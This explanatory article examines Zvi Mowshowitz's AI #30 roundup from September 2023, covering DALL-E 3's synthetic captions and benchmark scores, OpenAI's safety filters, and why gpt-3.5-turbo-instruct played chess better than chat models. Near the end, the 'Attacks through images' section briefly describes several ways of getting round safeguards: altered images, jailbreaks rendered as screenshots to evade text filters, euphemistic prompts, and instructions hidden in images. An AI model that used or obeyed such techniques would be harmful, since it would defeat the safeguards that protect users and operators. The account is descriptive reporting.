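# AI #30: DALL-E 3, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and chess in September 2023

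## What was AI #30, and what does it take to follow it?

AI #30 is the 21 September 2023 issue of a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He publishes the series on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and reposts it on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about the dangers of advanced AI. The issue is named after two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced DALL-E 3, an image generator, and released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a cheap text model that the title calls "GPT-3.5-Instruct-Turbo".

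Mowshowitz opens by assessing both models. He thought DALL-E 3 was a substantial leap for users who could do without adult content and pictures of public figures, since it could follow much more complex requests than existing image models. He reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player. He attributed its strong performance for the price to a "relative lack of destructive RLHF", but said that for most purposes it was still substantially behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. RLHF is a stage of training in which human ratings steer a model's answers. The most interesting question the issue raises is whether RLHF really had destroyed anything, and most of the background below is there to help answer it.

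### How the issue is built

The roundup has about twenty headings. It begins with "mundane utility", Mowshowitz's phrase for the practical use people already get out of AI, such as diagnosing eye diseases that week, and then covers cases where AI fails to provide it. Google's chatbot Bard, chess and image generation follow. Mowshowitz notes under deepfakes and spam that Amazon had limited authors to self-publishing three books a day. The new releases include AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind tool that classifies 71 million genetic mutations by their likely effects, and a policy from the AI company Anthropic that sorts models by danger. The issue then covers regulation, opinion polls, the problem of controlling machines smarter than people, and the people who do and don't worry that AI will kill everyone, before ending with jokes.

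A typical entry is a link or a quoted post with a few sentences of comment, usually opinionated. Mowshowitz thinks human extinction is a real possibility and calls open-sourcing AI models "the worst thing you can do". He also uses AI products eagerly and says he is not afraid of image models. The investor Elad Gil described himself as an optimist about AI in the short term and a "doomer" in the long term, and Mowshowitz found this view similar in many ways to his own.

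Mowshowitz writes within days of the news, and his longest item on work suffered for it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. By Mowshowitz's account, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and raised the quality of their work by 40%, though he was unsure what that last figure measured. They did worse on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 gives a convincing wrong answer to it.

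The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* supports the first two figures, at 12.2% and 25.1%, but its quality gain is smaller than he reported. Average scores were 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write prompts, a gain of 30 to 34%. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard puts the gain at about 32% in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

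Mowshowitz wrote that the overview session "cut the damage by 43%" on the misleading task, but the damage was greater with the overview. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview. GPT-4 therefore lowered the share of correct answers by 13.9 percentage points without the overview and 24.5 with it. Since 13.9 is 43% less than 24.5, he probably swapped the two groups. The mistake matters a little because he went on to predict that users would learn when to distrust the AI, but the one group that had received some instruction did worst.

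### Pretraining, tuning and chat

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In *pretraining*, its developers feed it a very large body of writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They do this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. Each term is close to zero when the model gives the actual token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

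Pretraining doesn't aim to make a model helpful. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. It may also learn skills that nobody set out to teach. For example, if the training text includes records of chess games, the model can lower its error by getting better at predicting the moves.

In *instruction tuning*, the next step, developers continue training on examples that pair a request with a good response, so that the model becomes likely to continue a request by responding to it. A further step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Usually, they maximise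 the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where r is the reward for answer y to request x, π is the model under training, π₀ is the model before this step, and β sets how heavily to penalise drift from π₀.

That penalty exists because the reward covers only what raters notice. They judge tone, caution and usefulness, but few will ever judge a chess move. An ability from pretraining could fade during RLHF, or become harder to reach by ordinary prompting, while the ratings go up. This is the effect Mowshowitz meant by "destructive".

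Completion and chat models differ in both training and input. A *completion model* takes a single piece of text and continues it. On the day of the release, a customer reported on OpenAI's developer forum that the new model continued "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8 9". A *chat model* takes a list of messages from a user and an assistant, often with general instructions on top. Software joins the messages with special markers, and the model writes the next assistant message. Its developers have tuned it on dialogues in this format.

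Outsiders could not easily separate the effect of the training from the effect of the input format. Another participant in the thread typed one of the chat markers into the new model's input to see whether it would behave like a chat model. The system split the marker into six ordinary tokens instead of treating it as one special token. So anyone who compared gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a chat model in 2023 was changing both factors at once.

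### gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 2023–2026

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to replace older models it was retiring. In July 2023, OpenAI reported in *GPT-4 API general availability* that its four-month-old chat interface already accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API, which lets other companies' software call them. It therefore labelled the older completion interface, which dated from June 2020, as "legacy". It also planned to switch off the old completion models on 4 January 2024 to make better use of its computing capacity. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would replace eight of them, including text-davinci-003, and OpenAI said it had no plans for further public completion models beyond the replacements on its list.

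The same announcement describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as "an InstructGPT-style model, trained similarly to `text-davinci-003`". OpenAI had introduced RLHF for following instructions with the InstructGPT models in early 2022, and text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF. The contrast with the chat models is therefore between two kinds of tuned model, and Mowshowitz's phrase "relative lack" of RLHF suggests less RLHF rather than none. OpenAI also offered an untuned model that summer, davinci-002, a base model with pretraining only. OpenAI did not say how much tuning gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received, or what kind.

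OpenAI announced the release by email on 18 September 2023, three days before the roundup. It promised the same speed and price as its turbo chat models ($1.50 per million tokens of input and $2 per million of output). According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, text-davinci-003 had cost $20 per million. Customers who switched paid a tenth as much or less, which explains much of the enthusiasm. But the replacement lacked a feature that had let users supply the beginning and end of a text and have the model fill the gap. The forum thread began with a question about this missing feature.

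Users could also request log probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was useful to anyone curious about what the model had learned. On 19 September the programmer Simon Willison added the model to LLM, his software for running language models. In *LLM 0.11*, Willison (2023) highlighted this option, which showed up to five alternatives, with their scores, for every token in the output. The chat interface still lacked it in July, and OpenAI counted it among the gaps left to close. Given a chess position, these scores show how the model divides its probability among several candidate moves, while a plain reply shows only the move it picked.

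The model Mowshowitz had called "the latest hotness" aged quickly. OpenAI's later documentation page for it, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, rates its intelligence as low and its speed as slow. It could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, a few thousand words, and its knowledge stopped in September 2021. On 26 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the model, along with others whose use was declining, on 28 September 2026.

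OpenAI appears to have shut the model down on schedule. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), an article on a technology blog, reports that the shutdown happened on 28 September. The blog is a minor source, but other records are consistent with its report. By November OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public tracker of software lifetimes, lists davinci-002, which was due to close on the same day, as ending on schedule. The tracker also lists 23 October 2026 as the end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the chat models in the original comparison. Researchers can no longer rerun the 2023 chess games through OpenAI's ordinary service and have to rely on games and logs saved at the time.

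### Reading a chess rating

Those games produced Elo ratings. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result. With a win worth 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a player rated Ra can expect this many points per game against a player rated Rb:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If a player rated 1750 faces one rated 2000, the difference is 250. Dividing by 400 gives 0.625, and 10 to the power 0.625 is about 4.22, so the weaker player's expected score is E = 1/5.22, or about 0.19. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 19 points.

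Testers use the formula in reverse to estimate a model's rating from its results. If a model scores a fraction s of the available points against an opponent with a known rating, its estimated rating is the opponent's rating plus 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). An even score means equal ratings, and a score of 64% means a lead of about 100 points. The estimate is imprecise when there are few games. Even after a hundred games with an even score, the 95% confidence interval extends nearly 70 points in each direction, or somewhat less if many of the games are draws. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, so the same player can have quite different ratings on a chess website and in an international federation's list.

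The chess tests often mention PGN and Stockfish. Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the standard text format for chess games. It has a header with the players' names and often their ratings, followed by the moves in the form "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", which a completion model can continue. Stockfish is a free chess engine. At full strength it is far better than any human, but testers can weaken it in steps until it makes a suitable opponent. The ratings attached to those weaker settings are approximate, and any error in them carries over to the model's estimated rating.

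## What was new in DALL-E 3, and how good were the roundup's guesses about it?

OpenAI announced DALL-E 3 on Wednesday 20 September 2023, the day before AI #30 came out. Mowshowitz hadn't used it and was judging from OpenAI's sample pictures, which he found gorgeous but "highly hand picked". People would use the model through ChatGPT, which would turn a rough idea into a detailed prompt and accept corrections in plain language. On its announcement page, *DALL·E 3*, OpenAI promised images that "exactly adhere" to the user's text, where earlier systems tended to skip words.

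Verdict, a business news site, reported that ChatGPT Plus and enterprise customers would get the model in October. Mowshowitz expected it early in the month. The full release seems to have come somewhat later, since The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 now available for paid ChatGPT accounts, artists can opt out* includes an OpenAI post about it from 19 October.

OpenAI said the model would decline requests for public figures by name and for pictures in the style of a living artist. PetaPixel's *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023) also mentions limits on violent, sexual and hateful content. Artists could fill in a form to keep their work out of training, and Mowshowitz pointed out that they had to do this themselves. The Decoder reported that the form covered only future models, not DALL-E 3.

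### Better captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, much of it from the web. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's October 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues argue that web text is poor training data. People who write captions name the main subject but leave out the background, the colours, the number of objects and their positions. Some captions are advertisements or jokes. One picture of a quilt and an iron was captioned "is he finished...just about!" Training on many such pairs does little to teach a model to follow every word of a caption.

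To fix this, OpenAI had another model write new descriptions of all the pictures. This captioner learns to predict the next token, as a language model does in pretraining, but it also receives a list of numbers that summarizes the picture. The list comes from CLIP, an older OpenAI model that gives similar numbers to a picture and a text that match.

At first the captioner gave as few details as the human-written captions it had learned from. The researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of long descriptions covering surroundings, visible text, style and colours, then used it to caption the whole training set. For the quilt, its caption now mentioned pastel patchwork, floral patterns and steam from the iron.

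To see whether this helped, the researchers trained three otherwise identical image models: one on the original captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions and one on 95% long ones. Each model made 50,000 pictures, which were scored by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption, times 100. Both models trained with synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when tested on human captions, and markedly higher when tested on long synthetic ones. The score also rose as the share of long captions increased from 80% to 90% to 95%. A model with 65% was so far behind that they dropped it midway.

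OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. The original captions help keep the image model from depending on the captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a".

These scores may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the captioner also used CLIP to encode each picture. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper from OpenAI's competitor Stability AI, provides a better check. It compared a model trained on original captions with one trained on an even mix of original and synthetic captions. On GenEval, a test that measures the share of correct pictures, the mix raised the overall score from 43% to 50% and the score for two objects in two specified colours from 12% to 25%.

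So recaptioning works, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of DALL-E 3's progress it explains. Betker and colleagues note that the model had many other improvements, which they did not test separately.

### From request to picture

The image model was trained mostly on long captions, so it does worse when a user types only a few words. To fix this, OpenAI has GPT-4 expand the request into a description of 15 to 80 words.

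"Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter" comes from DrawBench, a set of prompts that image generators tend to get wrong. GPT-4 expanded its nine words to 48, describing a person at a pizza counter who holds a gigantic coin while an astonished cashier hands over a tiny pizza, with toppings and amazed customers in the background. The image model no longer has to interpret the wordplay, because the new text states which object is huge, which is tiny and who is holding each.

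A text encoder then turns the description into lists of numbers. The image model, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using those numbers to steer towards a picture that fits the text. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into the full-size picture. Betker and colleagues show the best of four attempts at the pizza prompt, so their example shows that the process can succeed but not how often.

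### How well it followed prompts

OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that can read images mark DrawBench pictures as correct or incorrect. With the original short prompts, DALL-E 3 got 70.4% right, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open-weight model. With expanded prompts, DALL-E 3 rose to 81.0%, while the other two gained only three or four points. Expansion evidently helps most when a model has learned from long captions. GPT-4 was no better than chance at some judging tasks, including counting, so OpenAI also asked people to rate the pictures, and they preferred DALL-E 3 too.

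People also compared DALL-E 3's images side by side with those from Midjourney 5.2, a commercial rival, and OpenAI converted their choices into Elo ratings. DALL-E 3 led by 258 points at following the prompt, which on the usual scale means winning about 82% of comparisons. It led by only 43 points (56%) for style and 22 (53%) for coherence, meaning plausible bodies and objects. But the raters judged prompt following against the expanded captions, the kind of text DALL-E 3 handles best.

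Mowshowitz's rule of thumb for the older models was that you could get one element of each kind, but "good luck" getting two. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a fair test of this. It uses 553 short prompts of six types and checks the resulting images with an object detector. The detector's results matched human judgments 83% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

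The rule was already out of date for objects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew one requested object in 97% of pictures and two different ones in only 38%, but Stable Diffusion XL drew two in 74%. The rule still held for colours. Stable Diffusion XL gave a single object the right colour 85% of the time, but drew two objects in their own colours only 23% of the time. If the errors were independent, that rate would be about 53% (0.74 × 0.85 × 0.85). The model was probably mixing up the colours, which Ghosh and colleagues had seen in an earlier version.

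Esser and colleagues reported that DALL-E 3 scored 87% on prompts for two objects and 45% on those for two coloured objects, so Mowshowitz's cautious "Now, perhaps, you can" was about right.

DALL-E 3 still struggled with positions, scoring 43%. Betker and colleagues blamed the captioner, which was unreliable about where objects were. They also warned that DALL-E 3 left out or added letters when it wrote words, but OpenAI promised in its release post, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, that the model could "reliably render" text. The researchers' warning was correct, as DALL-E 3 later scored just 24% for text in *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

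### Refusals around the model

Many of the limits Mowshowitz regretted were outside the image model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company removed the most explicit pictures from the training data but relaxed the broad filters it had used for DALL-E 2, partly because they removed too many images of women. An early version of DALL-E 3 could still produce sexual images, so OpenAI added several checks. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others, classifiers and blocklists screened the text, and another classifier screened the finished picture.

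When a request asked for LeBron James as a jockey, the rewriting replaced his name with "a professional basketball player". The early model sometimes drew a celebrity even when the prompt named nobody, which is one reason for the check on finished pictures. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from early users that seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image-generation side blocked 29.0%, and 0.7% still produced a public figure. On a hard set of 64 offensive pictures, many with only a small offensive area, the first version of the filter for sexual content caught one and the final version caught 50.

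### The open-weight forecast

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out checks like these. Mowshowitz opposed releasing the weights of language models but was relaxed about image models. He guessed that open models would take "six months to a year" to match DALL-E 3's ability to follow prompts, which would be between late March and late September 2024.

An early sign came in March 2024, when Esser and colleagues reported a GenEval score of 74% for their largest Stable Diffusion 3 model, against 67% for DALL-E 3. They had copied OpenAI's recaptioning idea. But Stability AI had only promised to release the weights, and in June it released a smaller model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Black Forest Labs released another open-weight model, FLUX.1-dev, in August 2024. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists scores of 62% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 66% for FLUX.1-dev. GenEval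 scores can shift by a point or two between runs, so FLUX.1-dev was level with DALL-E 3 after less than eleven months.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, using 600 prompts with up to ten requirements each and having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check every requirement. DALL-E 3 beat both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which came out in October 2024. The gap was widest on prompts that combined several concepts or features, where DALL-E 3 scored 71% and FLUX.1-dev scored 46%.

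| Model | Weights released | GenEval, overall | GenEval, two coloured objects | UniGenBench++, short English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 55% | 23% | 40.2% |
| DALL-E 3 | no | 67% | 45% | 68.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 62% | 36% | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 66% | 45% | 61.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | – | – | 62.9% |
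| HiDream-I1-Full | April 2025 | – | – | 71.4% |
| GPT Image 1 | no | 84% | 61% | 92.5% |

Mowshowitz was writing about complicated directions, so the harder test is closer to what he meant. GenEval's prompts are simple, and its checker has become unreliable. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) offers some support for his forecast, ranking FLUX.1 and Ideogram 2.0 above the other models it compares, including DALL-E 3, although FLUX.1 also comes in closed versions. On balance, his forecast was right for simple requests and about half a year too early for complicated ones. The open models were also not entirely "unsafe", since Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.

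In March 2025, before HiDream-I1-Full passed DALL-E 3, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's image generator, also known as GPT Image 1. *GenOlympiad* (2026) lists GPT-Image-1.5 from later that year and GPT-Image-2 and 2.5 from 2026. Drawing two requested objects is no longer much of a challenge. *RAISE* (2026), which refines pictures over several rounds, gets 100% on that part of GenEval. Open models still trail closed ones on newer tests. *WeLM-Image* (2026) reports 63.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 53.1 for the open-weight FLUX.2-dev on one of them, Qwen-Image-Bench.

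### Attacks through images

Mowshowitz thought "the actual alignment issue" would be adversarial attacks using images given to a model as input. An attacker can alter an image, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model reading it misbehaves. He wrote that some of these attacks had no known defence, and mentioned widespread speculation that this was why GPT-4 had launched without image input.

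DALL-E 3 was no test of this because it accepted only text, so attackers had to use words. OpenAI reports that people could get images of blood by asking for "red liquid", and that testers got images of public figures by hinting at who the figures were.

OpenAI brought image input to ChatGPT that autumn and published a separate system card for GPT-4 with vision four days after the roundup. OpenAI had turned known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, into screenshots, which a filter on typed text can't catch. This is cruder than altering pixels, but both methods attack the model through its image input. In 2025 researchers could still hijack commercial assistants with instructions hidden in images. Mowshowitz had identified a lasting weakness, though for DALL-E 3 itself OpenAI focused on the more ordinary problems of nudity, celebrities and stereotypes.

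## How well did gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play chess, and why did the chat models play worse?

On 18 September 2023, the day OpenAI announced gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Grant Slatton (2023) posted on X that the model "can play chess around 1800 Elo". Slatton had recently tried to get GPT-4 to play, using detailed instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. He had expected it to play at about 1000 Elo, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

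The prompt that worked had no instructions, only text that looked like the PGN record of a grandmaster game and stopped where the model had to move. The model continued the text, and Slatton used the first move it wrote. He then added Stockfish's reply to the record by hand and sent it back to the model.

Playing this way on Lichess, a free chess website, the model beat Stockfish at level 4 (about 1700 Elo) and lost "respectably" to level 5 (about 2000). It never tried an illegal move in these games. A few hand-played games can't establish a rating, but Slatton quoted another user who had run 150 automated games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, in which 99.7% of the model's roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

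### Acher's 878 games

The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher was sceptical of chess claims based on a handful of games, so he spent $100 on a larger test. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports 878 games that four OpenAI models played against weakened versions of Stockfish and a program that picks legal moves at random. The header in his prompts described an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812.

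| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1696–1743 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1305–1371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | – |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 73 | 72 (99%) | – |

The table covers games against Stockfish, but text-davinci-003's total also includes games against the random mover. The higher rating in each range excludes games with an illegal move, and the lower one counts them as losses.

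The lower figure is fairer for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because it was losing most of the excluded games. In 49 of the 70, the illegal "move" was the text "1-0", which records a win for White. The model had Black in all but one of these, so it was in effect resigning. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, while only four were unclear. Acher's header probably made these resignations more likely, since it already gave the result of the game as 1-0.

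Most of the other illegal moves were also formatting errors. The model sometimes promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, or began writing an annotator's comment instead of a move. Only six of the 439 games, or 1.4%, ended with an ordinary move that the position did not allow, such as moving a piece that shielded the king from check. GPT-4's illegal moves were nearly all of this kind, though Acher automatically corrected its pawn promotions and did not correct gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's.

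Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at 1750 Elo, give or take 50. The estimate depends mainly on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The model's rating was 1742 over all games at temperature 0, and 1519 at 0.8. Changing the champions' names and lowering the ratings in the header made no real difference. GPT-4's rating is much less certain because it scored 4.5 points in 94 games, and one more win would have moved the estimate noticeably.

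Slatton's estimate of 1800 was therefore slightly high, but he was right about the big difference between the models. Mowshowitz's summary also holds up, except that GPT-4 could often finish a legal game, while gpt-3.5-turbo almost never could.

### Was there a chess engine behind it?

OpenAI had published nothing about the model's chess, and some people suspected that the company's service was secretly passing positions to an ordinary chess engine. The way the model played makes this very unlikely.

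*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. This is a terrible move, and the sensible reply is to develop your pieces and take the advantage. The model moved its own king out too. That was a bad move but a good prediction of what a person would play, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in.

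Carlini then tested the model on several thousand tactical puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle came from a real game, so he could give the model the full record up to that point, and it had to find every move of the solution. He also used a program to construct a different legal game that ended in the same position. In these games, the players made absurd moves, such as giving away queens for nothing. The model solved half as many puzzles after the constructed games as after the real ones.

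An ordinary chess engine works from the current position, so the earlier moves should hardly matter, but they greatly affect a text predictor's play. Carlini suggested that the model may have treated the strange moves as evidence of weak players and predicted weak moves to match. Alternatively, the strange moves may have made its internal representation of the board less accurate.

A smaller accident supports the same conclusion. One of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, written "O-O" in PGN, and the model continued with "-O", which changed the move to queenside castling, "O-O-O".

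To test whether a text predictor could learn this much chess without help, Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained a small language model from scratch. It had 50 million parameters and learned from 5 million games in PGN. Karvonen trained it only to predict the next character, without giving it the rules or pictures of the board. After one day on four consumer graphics cards, it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Memorization can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 of its games, every one had left the training data by the tenth move.

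Karvonen also tested whether the model represented the board internally. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Karvonen trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to identify what was on each square. The best probe was right for 99.2% of squares over 10,000 games. The same kind of probe on an untrained model was right for about 71%, which is possible because so many squares are empty. A linear probe is too simple to work out the position by itself, so the trained model's activations must have already represented it.

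Another probe classified White as weak (rated below 1516) or strong (above 2029) with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% for the untrained model. This gives some support to Carlini's first suggestion. A model trained on game records does estimate how good the players are, because this helps it predict their moves. Karvonen had not yet tested whether altering the activations changed the model's moves, so the probes show that the model contained this information, but not how it used it.

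### Tuning, data or format

Mowshowitz and Slatton both blamed RLHF for the chat models' poor play. The best evidence for this came from Boris Power, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote on X in August 2023 that nothing had been published but that the Elo was "around 1800". Slatton understood this to be about GPT-4. If so, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that played about as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and was more than 400 points stronger than the public chat version. But OpenAI did not release the games behind the figure.

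Acher's results don't quite show that training for chat makes GPT worse at a well-defined problem, though he called them "the first solid evidence" that it does. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were different models that may have learned from different data, and he had to prompt them differently. RLHF alone can't explain why the chat models played worse, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had probably been trained with it too.

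Comparing the base and chat versions of a single model gives a cleaner test of chat tuning. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, did this with ChessGPT, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on chess games and websites. On checkmate puzzles, the base version found the right move in 27.9% of positions and the chat version in 21.3%, though the margins of error overlap. The base version's answers were legal moves 83.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the chat version. With ten tries per position, the base version found the right move in 58.7% of positions and the chat version in 38.0%, and the margins of error no longer overlap. So chat tuning can make a model worse at chess. It may also have made ChessGPT's answers less varied, which would make extra tries less useful. The drop is much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's models,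 but OpenAI's tuning may have been different from ChessGPT's.

Training data probably explain the ability. The clearest sign is that text-davinci-003, also a completion model, received the same kind of prompt and failed within 20 moves in every game. Being able to continue a PGN record is therefore not enough, and the model must also have learned chess, presumably from many games. OpenAI confirmed part of this in December 2023, when *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reported that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Karvonen cited the disclosure as a reason to think that the instruct model's chess was "not magic".

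However, the note is about GPT-4, which played badly, so good data can't be enough on its own. OpenAI has not said which games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from, so the link between its strength and this particular collection remains a guess. One user in Slatton's thread suspected that the company had improved the new model's chess because somebody had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and it would not explain why OpenAI didn't improve GPT-4's chess too.

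The remaining explanation is the chat format, which splits up the game record that a completion model would receive whole. When Acher gave the chat models his PGN header, they tended to explain chess instead of playing it. He eventually told them to act as a grandmaster and sent each move as a separate message, labelling even the model's own earlier moves as the user's. The pretraining data probably contained no chess games in that format.

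*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post from before the instruct model's success, had already argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt, despite the funny videos of its illegal moves. A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives a more extreme example of the prompt's effect. It shows models a drawing of the board along with the move history and asks for moves as coordinates, such as "e2e4". Only 86.9% of GPT-4's first attempts were legal, compared with 99.3% of its moves in Acher's games. GPT-4's rating there in November 2026 was 6, far below the 400 assigned to a program that moves at random.

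In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight ran the most direct test of the format's effect, using GPT-4o, a later chat model. Dynomight added a few short examples to the prompt and told the model to write out the whole game so far before giving its next move. This places an unbroken record of the game just before the move the model has to predict. GPT-4o then played nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its parameters had not changed, so the tuning had not erased its ability to play chess.

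The three explanations are fairly compatible. Pretraining on many good games gave the models the ability to play chess, and chat tuning, together with the format it teaches, made that ability hard to elicit. "Destructive" seems too strong a word for chat tuning's effect on GPT-4o. It's harder to say whether the word is too strong for the GPT-4 of 2023, since that was a different model and OpenAI never offered the public an untuned version for comparison.

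### Language models' chess in 2025 and 2026

Chat models eventually became strong at chess mostly through reasoning rather than better prompts. *Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they answer, but the early ones still played poorly. In August 2025 Kaggle, a competition platform owned by Google, launched its Game Arena with a chess exhibition between language models. The Spectator found the standard low, although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated OpenAI's o3 at only 758 Elo with a low reasoning setting, even though the test let models ask for a list of the legal moves.

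The results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In July, *ChessBench* (2026), a benchmark by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first, at 1149 Elo, the level of a casual player. In October, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated the same model at 2201, strong enough to beat most club players. Game Arena's November results, reported in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), differ from both.

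| Model | *ChessBench* | Bhaskar and colleagues | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | *Schedule, Rank, Profile* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2243 | 1648 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2201 | 2178 | 1315 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | 2071 | 1587 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 1996 | 1437 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | – | 523 | 1245 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | – | – | 1643 | – |

The leaderboard column gives each model's best rating across its reasoning settings, which for GPT-5.6-Sol is its rating on the high setting.

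The ratings disagree partly because they use different scales. Game Arena sets the weakest of its 39 models to 0, so its numbers only show how far apart the models are. Bhaskar and colleagues calibrated their opponents to Lichess ratings, which run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. The leaderboard also uses a Lichess scale. It rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178 and gives an estimated FIDE equivalent of about 2040. A correction of that size can't account for a gap of more than a thousand points. No fixed conversion can either, because GPT-5.5 rates about 600 points *higher* on ChessBench than on the leaderboard.

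The treatment of illegal moves can substantially affect a model's rating. ChessBench publishes a "coherence" score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without any illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, so up to 19% of its games contained at least one illegal move. If 19% did and each counted as a loss, its rating would drop by about 70 points against equally strong opponents. Against much weaker opponents, it could score at most about 81% however well it played, so the Elo formula would put its rating at most about 250 points above theirs.

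Other tests penalize illegal moves less severely. In *Game Arena* (2026), the model gets the position and the full move history but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it is told so and can try again, and it loses only after a set number of failures. The leaderboard allows one retry. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, the web page for LLM Chess, describes a limit of three mistakes per turn. A model that makes one illegal move every few games is barely penalized under these rules, but under Acher's it would have lost each game in which it made one.

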